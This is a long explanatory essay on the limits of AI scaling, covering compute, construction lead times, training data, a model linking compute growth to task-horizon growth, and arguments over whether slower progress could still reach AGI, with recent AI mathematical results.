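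Evidence for Fu's view comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the amount of work AI agents can do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Dettmers's two years aren't over, but there was no sign in the first year of the limit he predicted. He is right that growth in computing power now depends heavily on spending. Performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and the largest companies' capital spending grew about 1.8-fold in 2026. Together these give the 2.5-fold growth in computing power. If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, computing power would grow only 1.8-fold.

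### Construction

*Lead time* is the time between planning a project and using the result. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A $10 billion to $30 billion project takes two to three years and may also need its own power plant. A $300 billion project would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in project size adds about a year to the lead time.

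Construction times vary a lot between projects. xAI built Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's much larger Hyperion site would take four to five years.

A long lead time delays growth without slowing it, as long as companies order each data centre before they have finished the last one. Growth slows if lead times keep getting longer, or if investors wait to see what one cluster earns before they pay for one ten times as large.

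Suppose investors want to see six months of sales before each tenfold expansion. If a cluster takes a year to build, they can expand every 18 months, which is 4.6-fold growth a year. If it takes two years, growth falls to 2.5-fold, and if it takes four years, to 1.7-fold. Growth slows in this example because investors wait longer to find out whether the last investment worked, even though they never run out of money.

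Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that kept growing 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add only half as much delay as it assumed, and that companies could shorten lead times by starting on permits before they had funding.

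Construction in 2026 went faster than this argument suggests. Epoch AI (2025) had already found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. That figure excludes earlier planning, because Epoch AI counts from when work on the land becomes visible or permits show that it has begun. Hyperion is now due to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about three years after work began. Companies have also signed contracts for years ahead instead of waiting for results.

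The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 earlier systems, found a doubling time of nine months. The newer estimate is too uncertain to show that growth has sped up, but there is no sign of a slowdown up to mid-2026.

Growth in the size of the largest AI computing sites may be starting to slow. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, until the second half of 2027. The next record, at a Google site in October 2027, would be only 1.8 times as large, whereas the trend would have brought more than a fourfold increase over the preceding 15 months. Epoch AI expects Hyperion and another large site to bring the record back near the trend soon afterwards, but warns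 that delays are more likely than early completions. Total computing power could keep growing in the meantime, because companies can add chips at other sites.

### Data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. Much of this is too poor or repetitive to be useful. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If datasets keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027.

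Training data does not have to grow as fast as compute, because developers also use compute to make models larger. At about 20 tokens per parameter, 100 times the compute requires only ten times the data. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would still need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI thinks that images, audio and video could triple the available data, which would be just enough. *Slowdown After 2028* warns that mixture-of-experts models could run out of data sooner, because they use only some of their parameters on each token and need more text for each parameter they use.

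*Synthetic data*, which AI generates, can fill part of the gap. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test of one method, rewriting existing texts. A model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions of a set of texts answered about 29% of questions on a factual quiz correctly, compared with about 24% for a model trained ten times on the originals. Rewriting helps a model learn more from existing text, but it adds no new facts.

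Dettmers, despite his scepticism about AGI, helped develop a way to generate almost unlimited training data for programming. He and his colleagues took working code, picked a function at random and told a large model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it. There usually wasn't, but the model found other things to improve, and they trained a smaller model on what it did. On the code used for this training, the small model matched or beat the large one. The method improves small models, but it is much less clear that it could improve the best ones, since it needs a capable model to begin with.

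Repeatedly training on AI output can also make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models lose rare information when each one learns from the output of the last. Developers can largely avoid this by keeping human text in the training data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces human text more directly, because the model learns from its own attempts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained a model this way without showing it any worked solutions, and that the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. RL works best on tasks whose answers can be checked, so running out of human text would matter most for work that depends on judgement.

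AI has kept improving into the period when Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run out. Leading developers no longer publish the size of their datasets, so nobody else knows how much unused text they have.

### Which limits will bind first?

The first constraints are grid connections and supplies of memory and chip packaging, which were already delaying projects in 2026. Developers can solve much of the power problem with money, by building their own generators or moving to places where the grid has spare capacity. Money helps less with chips in the short run. A developer can outbid its rivals, but total supply grows only when manufacturers expand, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

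Construction is the next constraint. The largest sites will probably fall behind their growth trend in 2027, and the need for new chip factories would become a bigger obstacle towards 2030. Companies can make up for long lead times by ordering earlier, but that means betting on demand several years ahead.

Human text will probably run short at around the same time, in 2027 or 2028. Developers can't buy much more of it at any price, but they can pay for synthetic data, RL problems and work by human experts. These should be enough to keep models improving at programming and mathematics.

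Latency is unlikely to limit AI scaling before 2031, and there is no reliable date for when hardware improvement might halt. Overcoming either limit would require new inventions, and spending more on existing technology wouldn't help much.

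## How fast would AI improve if computing power grew more slowly?

Growth in computing power is likely to slow around 2030, as money, grid connections or chip factories run short. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is technically feasible for AI's inputs to keep growing at the current rate until about then, but experts disagree about what happens afterwards. How much AI progress would slow depends mostly on whether better algorithms also need more computing power.

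Whitfill and colleagues give the most explicit estimate, which is that growth in AI's time horizon slows in exact proportion to growth in compute. AI has since progressed faster than their model can easily explain, so the exact proportion is doubtful. But the model still shows which assumptions would lead to a smaller or larger slowdown.

### How the model works

The model has two equations. One gives the time horizon:

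*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is a multiplier for algorithm quality, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

The other equation is a standard one that economists use for research of all kinds. It gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*¹⁻ᵇ × *E*ˡ

*E* is research compute, the compute that developers spend on experiments, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *l* sets how much extra experiments help. If *l* is 1, doubling research compute doubles the speed of improvement. The exponent *b* sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If *b* were zero, a fixed amount of research would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. When *b* is above zero, that percentage shrinks as the algorithms get better. (The letters have nothing to do with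 those in the scaling law for text prediction.)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is *k* × *E*ˡ / *A*ᵇ. More research compute raises this rate, and past progress lowers it. If research compute grows steadily, the two effects balance when algorithms improve at *l*/*b* times the growth rate of research compute. If algorithms improved any faster, *A*ᵇ would outgrow *E*ˡ and their improvement would slow.

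Now let *s* be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training compute and research compute both grow at a rate *g*, the horizon's growth rate is

*s* × (1 + *l*/*b*) × *g*

OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. On this model, *s* must have been constant too, which makes *F* a power law. The coefficient of *g* is therefore constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

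Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for *l*/*b* at OpenAI. Together these give an exponent of 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon then grows by a factor of 4^0.885, or about 3.4, and doubles every 6.8 months, very close to the seven months METR had measured. If compute grows half as fast, doubling each year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

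The match is encouraging, but any two exponentially growing quantities will be correlated over time, whether or not one causes the other. The claim that slower compute growth would cause slower progress depends on the second equation, in which only research compute improves algorithms.

### A test on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If *F* is a power law, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

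The relationship roughly held over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation in 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. But the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest model with too little data for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with what a model with the ideal balance of size and data would have needed to reach the same loss, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9%.

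A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972. It has an extra parameter, so it was likely to fit a little better, but it also gives much more pessimistic forecasts. The data are also weak, because the researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. They don't consider the test decisive. It also provides no evidence about the second equation, because comparing models with identical algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve.

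### From days to a month

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that if compute growth slows as OpenAI projects, AI will be able to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than without the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

The same rule applies to the faster pace of 2026, when METR's horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Starting from 16 hours, the limit of METR's test before November, it takes about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours. The last column starts instead from a 40-hour work week, which the best models had reached by November.

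| Growth rate of compute | Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From a work week to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Half | 7.2 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| A quarter | 14.4 months | 49 months | 30 months |

Halving compute growth would therefore only return progress to about its 2019 to 2025 pace, which few people at the time called slow. People also couldn't necessarily hand over every task of up to a month to an AI with a one-month horizon. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

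### The model against the results of 2026

On the old seven-month doubling trend, AI would have reached a one-week horizon around the start of 2028. With the projected slowdown in compute, the main forecast put this about two years later, and the flattening-curve version put it seven years later. AI reached it in November 2026. METR's new tasks may make that date somewhat too early, but they can't plausibly explain an eight-year gap, so the flattening-curve version looks wrong.

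The speed-up is hard to reconcile with the main version too. If horizon growth is strictly proportional to compute growth, cutting the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 requires compute to grow about 15-fold a year instead of fourfold. Compute doesn't seem to have grown nearly that fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and chip sales have grown more slowly than that since 2024.

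Algorithms may have improved much faster than the model assumes. Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. If compute grew fourfold a year and *s* stayed at 0.454, a doubling time of 3.6 months would need algorithms to improve about 40-fold a year. That is within the range of estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026), which runs from threefold to 60-fold. But according to the model, research compute has grown far too slowly to produce such a rate, so something else must have contributed, possibly the shift of compute into reinforcement learning (RL) or help from AI in research.

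If the shift to RL explains the speed-up, the old proportion could return once the shift is over. AI would then be further along than the model predicted, but its progress would still slow when compute growth slows.

### If computing power stopped growing altogether

When compute is flat, *E* is constant, and the growth of algorithms depends only on how good they already are. The second equation then has an exact solution:

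*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × (1 + *b* × *r* × *t*)^(1/*b*)

Here *A*₀ is the level of algorithms when compute stops growing, and *r* is how fast they were improving at that moment. After a while, the 1 in the brackets hardly matters, and *A* grows in proportion to *t* to the power 1/*b*. This growth never stops, but it isn't exponential, because each doubling takes 2ᵇ times as long as the one before. The OECD scenario in which each doubling takes 30% longer than the last follows the same pattern, with *b* at about 0.38.

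The horizon grows in proportion to *t* to the power *s*/*b*, more slowly than the algorithms improve. Its growth rate depends on *b*, which is hard to estimate because past data mostly constrain the ratio *l*/*b*. The table uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimates for the older trend, with *s* at 0.454 and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year when compute stops growing.

| | First doubling of the horizon | Each later doubling takes | From 16 hours to a working month |
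|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 7 months | the same time | 2 years |
| Flat compute, *b* = 0.32 | 1.6 years | 1.6 times as long as the last | about 10 years |
| Flat compute, *b* = 0.5 | 1.8 years | 2.1 times as long | about 20 years |
| Flat compute, *b* = 1 | 2.9 years | 4.6 times as long | about 140 years |

The value 0.32 corresponds to a guess by a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, who thought that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff. If algorithms are now improving 40-fold a year, all the flat-compute times shrink to about a third. Even then, the path to AGI in the bottom row would be so slow that anyone living through it would call it a stall.

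All of these figures assume that algorithms can improve forever and that the horizon responds in the same way at any scale. Some improvements clearly have limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient.

They also show that growth normally slows when inputs are fixed. This happens whenever a 1% improvement in a technology speeds up further improvement by less than 1%, and evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors puts the figure well below 1%. They leave open whether AI could be an exception, which might happen because AI can contribute to its own improvement.

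### Nesov's calculation

Flat compute is an extreme case, because chips would keep improving even if spending stopped growing. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) works out what would happen if spending were flat.

According to Nesov, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By 2024, the largest training systems had about 100,000 H100s, and Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips in 2026. The Abilene site would have roughly 160 times the computing power of GPT-4's system, which amounts to growth of 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a system was rising 2.35-fold a year, which implies about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered $140 billion just about plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

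Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028, training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes more than 22 years, until about 2050. In the comments, Nesov and a reader settled on a slightly milder slowdown, in which the biggest companies' spending still grows by 10% a year. Compute then grows about 1.55-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045.

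Most of his inputs have held up.

| | Nesov in 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the largest training runs | 3.55-fold | about fourfold up to July 2025, unclear since |
| Largest site in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 1 to 1.25 million | about 1.1 million |
| Yearly improvement in computing power per dollar | 1.4-fold | about 1.4-fold |
| Largest system in 2028, in H100 equivalents | 15 million | 3.7 million planned for January 2028 |
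| Yearly capital spending of one very large technology company | about $80 billion | $145 billion to $220 billion |

The fourfold growth also matches the average that Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade. The last two rows show that companies are spending far more than Nesov thought they could, but that the sites are behind schedule for his 2028 system unless a developer combines several of them for one training run. His $770 billion system for 2030 would cost about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. Spread over two years, it would cost $385 billion a year, or 1.75 times Amazon's 2026 plan, which is no longer unthinkable for one company. A slowdown around 2029 is still a reasonable guess, though slow construction may cause it before a lack of money does.

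Several commenters questioned the 1.4-fold figure. If chipmakers earned less, they might spend less on research and improve their chips more slowly, so the second 2,000-fold increase would take even longer. Lower profit margins on chips would have the opposite effect, but only once. Nesov calculated that eliminating the margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

Part of Nesov's argument looks weaker now. He suspected that reinforcement learning (RL) mostly brings out abilities a model already has from its earlier training. His evidence was a study in which RL-trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If RL adds nothing new, AI can't get far beyond what ordinary training on text provides, and slower growth in compute would hold back progress severely. But AI has since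 gone from handling tasks of an hour or two to tasks of a week, and has solved open problems in mathematics, during a period when developers relied heavily on RL. Nesov didn't particularly expect his slow scenario to happen, but he thought it was too plausible to rule out.

Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a drop from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold growth in compute would make AI progress almost four times slower. The length of tasks AI can do would then double in nearly 14 months instead of 3.6, or in more than two years instead of seven months. What AI could do after the slowdown would depend heavily on what it could do when the slowdown began. If AI could do week-long tasks in November 2026, then by the end of 2029 it could do tasks of about nine months at the old pace of doubling every seven months, or about 25 working years at the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months.

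Capabilities growth would also slow later than compute growth. One commenter on Nesov's essay expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032, because companies would still be learning to use the compute they had. The ideas equation also implies a lag. When research compute grows fourfold a year, the gap between the current rate of algorithmic progress and its new rate halves about every six months (taking *l* as 1), but when compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, halving the gap takes about two years.

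### A company that may lose its chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may soon provide some evidence. It requires licences for overseas data centres to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, promptly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

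This fits the view that progress depends on compute, but it is only an expectation. The time between releases is also a poor measure of progress, because a model that takes twice as long might be a bigger improvement. Losing chips is also different from slower growth in compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a developer that loses half its compute and then resumes growth of 2.5-fold a year ends up about nine months behind but improves as fast as before. The gap between Moonshot's releases would stay at a year only if its compute also grew more slowly from then on.

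OpenAI and Anthropic have also been getting better at preventing Chinese developers from using *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reports that this has contributed to delays at Z.AI, a rival of Moonshot whose next flagship model was due in November. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the lack of chips.

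Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, it shows how a shortage of compute can push developers towards methods that need less of it.

### What would break the model?

The most important assumption is that algorithms improve only through research compute, whereas many forecasts assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of compute. The table shows how much slower effective compute, and therefore the time horizon, would grow if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling.

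| What algorithmic progress depends on | Slowdown in progress |
|---|---|
| Research compute only | 50% |
| Research compute and human researchers | about 45% |
| Neither (threefold improvement every year regardless) | 28% |
| Neither (60-fold improvement every year regardless) | 13% |

The second row, Whitfill and colleagues' own variation, gives human researchers about two-thirds of the weight in research. But OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so staff growth can't offset much of the lost compute growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold staff growth for leading developers, which would reduce the slowdown to between 36% and 40%. If the same shortage of money also limited hiring, the slowdown would be back at 50%. Attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute have so far been inconclusive.

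The slowdown could also be worse than 50%, because the model assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of any amount of compute equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the explained efficiency gains up to 2023, measured in logarithms, to the two changes that save more compute at larger scales. The paper estimates that about a decade of algorithmic progress made very small training runs perhaps 20 times more efficient, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000 times for large ones. If the next improvements are similar, developers with flat compute may not discover them, because they would look unimpressive in small experiments. However, the largest models in the paper's experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure for large models relies on a very long extrapolation.

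Cunningham and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once they get too far ahead of the available compute. Capability then stops improving as soon as compute stops growing, however good the research is. But they also suggest that growing compute may have led researchers to methods that suit large scale. If that growth stopped, developers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed scale, as university labs with little compute already do. Z.AI's smaller model may be an early example of this.

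Developers could also change the share of their compute that they spend on final training runs, which the model holds constant. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs and about 90% on experiments. Raising the training share to 30% would triple the size of its final runs while cutting experiments by less than a quarter. That equals about ten months of growth in training compute at a rate of fourfold per year, but a company can't repeat this many times.

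The model also leaves out research done by AI. It treats compute as the only input to better algorithms, so adding AI researchers would make no difference unless they had more chips for their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecasts would no longer apply if AI could speed up progress with the chips developers already have.

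## Could slower progress still reach AGI?

Once computing power grows more slowly, more of AI's progress has to come from new methods. People who expect a slower path to AGI think researchers will keep finding them, even if it takes a decade or more. People who expect a stall think AGI needs abilities that AI lacks and that nobody is close to knowing how to add. Both groups mostly accept that making today's models bigger won't be enough, so they disagree mainly about how hard the remaining research is.

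### One S-curve after another

Computer chips improved for decades even though every method of improvement eventually stopped producing gains. Until about 2005, smaller transistors switched faster without making the chip run hotter. When that ended, clock speeds levelled off, and designers put several processors on each chip instead. Later they turned to chips specialised for graphics, and then for AI. Manufacturers also changed the shape of the transistor twice as it shrank, because the older shapes leaked too much current. Each method followed its own S-curve, but the next one usually arrived before progress had slowed much.

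AI's history looks similar so far. In 2012, researchers showed that deep neural networks could recognise images far better than older methods. They invented the transformer in 2017, began scaling up training on text in earnest around 2020, and added reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning in 2024. The gaps between these advances are five, three and four years, so they don't seem to be getting longer, though someone else might choose different advances. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, divided this history in much the same way in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought AI was now returning to research with much bigger computers.

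How far such a series can go depends on how much each new method adds. Ge and colleagues' theorem about products of sigmoids covers the case where new methods stop appearing. But progress can also stall while new methods keep appearing, if each adds less than the one before. Suppose the first new method multiplies capability by ten after three years, and AGI requires a 1,000-fold gain.

| Later methods | Ceiling on the total gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
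|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each, every three years | none | 9 years |
| Tenfold each, but each wait is 30% longer | none | 12 years |
| Every three years, adding the square root of ten, then the cube root, and so on | none | 33 years |
| Every three years, each gain being the last one to the power 0.7 | about 2,150-fold | 21 years |
| Every three years, each gain being the square root of the last | 100-fold | never |

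Progress doesn't necessarily stall when gains shrink. In the third row, the gains shrink forever but the total still has no limit. But the third and fifth rows are identical for the first two methods, which multiply capability by 10 and then by about 3.2, so someone watching in year six couldn't tell which of the two paths they were on.

Chipmakers kept their gains large by greatly increasing their research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI could follow that pattern only if companies kept enlarging their research budgets, which would be difficult after a slowdown disappointed investors. In aviation, supersonic flight was the next S-curve, but hardly anyone wanted to pay for it. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from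 1976 to 2003, and no airliner as fast has replaced it.

### Solving the missing abilities one at a time

Another argument for a slower path is based on what today's AI can't do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents still lacked several abilities, including *continual learning*, which means retaining what they learn from experience after training ends. A model's parameters normally stop changing once its developer releases it, so what it works out in one conversation isn't available in the next unless someone, or the model itself, has saved it as text.

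Karpathy also expected reliability to take a long time. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first "nine", and he said each further nine takes about as much work as the last. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three.

Sutskever was more concerned about *generalization*, which means doing well in situations unlike those in the training data. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for only 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He said today's models are an even more extreme version of the first student. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then level off, but he thought AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

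Both men expected researchers to supply what was missing, so neither forecast a permanent stall. Developers may not have to solve each problem completely. For example, an AI can write notes for its own later use, and its developer can retrain it every few months on what went wrong. This might be good enough for many jobs, though it falls short of full continual learning because a lot of skill is hard to write down.

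### Organisations that change slowly

A third group expects slow change for reasons that have little to do with AI's limits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

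Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. People sometimes cite this view as a forecast of slow progress in AI itself, which its proponents don't make. The paper charts opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. It places many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's harshest critics, in the quadrant that takes only the potential seriously, and defenders of existing professions and rules in the one that takes only the obstacles seriously. Few people work in the quadrant that takes both seriously, which the paper calls missing.

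Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI might find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. They start their analysis from that delay and ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

Slow adoption could hold back capability too, though less directly. Much of what skilled people know isn't in any text. The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) cites psychotherapy sessions, private business negotiations, and obscure factory tools that nobody has filmed. AI could learn such work by doing it under supervision, but only as fast as clinics and companies adopt it. Its abilities in those fields would then grow much more slowly than its abilities in mathematics and programming.

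### The case for a stall

The most widely cited evidence that current methods will fall short of AGI is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to a forum post by van der Weij, 67% of the 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies. The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents also expected human-like reasoning to need methods that are at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

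The survey is good evidence that AI researchers doubted scaling, but it doesn't show that they expected progress to stall. Karpathy and Sutskever could have given the same answer as the 76%. The question is also ambiguous about what counts as a current approach. Since the survey came out in March 2025, developers have greatly expanded their use of RL and built agents that run programs and check their own work. In mathematics, some of these agents write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. A respondent who wanted symbolic methods could reasonably feel vindicated, but developers added those methods as a tool and kept the neural network.

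*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, written in November 2025, goes much further and gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032. It argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, whereas AI has a large collection of frozen skills that it learned slowly. The main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. It reached the top league after imitating human games and then playing the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of playing time, so people learned the game more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players also thought AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because its opponents met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while it learned nothing from them.

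The comparison exaggerates the practical problem, because developers can copy an AI. If a million copies used what AlphaStar learned in 60,000 years, the training would come to about three weeks per copy. AlphaStar also dates from 2019 and started out knowing nothing but StarCraft, while a modern language model brings broad knowledge to each new task. But slow learning matters a great deal when there is little experience to learn from, or when the task changes before the AI has mastered it. The post argues that nearly every occupation changes in this way. Copying doesn't help when a new law or a rival's new product makes earlier training misleading.

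The post's very low probability depends on whether the missing abilities need separate discoveries. Sceptics often list six: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Suppose each discovery takes 18 years on average, with the same chance of success every year. If the abilities need six separate discoveries, the chance of having all six by the end of 2032 is about 0.1%, which matches the post. If one discovery supplied all six, the chance would be 32%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since an AI that could learn continually from its mistakes would also become more reliable.

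### Can AI discover anything new?

The post's boldest claim was that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. According to the post, even a million times more data and compute might not be enough for a model to produce one.

The claim held for about six months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the results that followed. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question about distances between points. In September, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians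 confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. The proof came 100 days later, which is a good reason to distrust confident lists of what current methods will never do.

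There are many more proofs, which makes it less likely that this one was a fluke. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, which its model produced by attempting about 4,000 open problems. Of these results, 63% fully solved a problem and another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted, which is a low success rate, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, too little for an enormous blind search.

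Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the rest were general proofs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) even calls the leading AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

The sceptical claim that AI recombines old ideas has some support. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from mathematicians, including Roman Sauer, who recognised his own technique in two of the solutions. But Sauer also called those solutions "deeply creative", because the two problems had almost nothing in common. He added that human mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) sees clever new ideas in the papers, although he knows of no direct practical use for any of them yet.

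Nobody can say yet how original Alpöge's Riemann proof is, because people are still working through it to find its main ideas. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, and says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

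The results refute the claim that language models can't produce anything new, but they are much weaker evidence against the argument about frozen skills. Slow learning does the least harm in a field like mathematics, where the rules never change, a computer can check the answers, and an AI can practise on as many problems as its developers can generate. Williams notes that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

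### Is reliability still missing?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that look trivially easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 136 questions and three close variations of each, making 544 in all. They kept only questions and variations that at least one of their test models had got wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer a question and all its variations correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row, the average fell to 86%.

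If every answer had the same independent 3% chance of being wrong, the models would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. They did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

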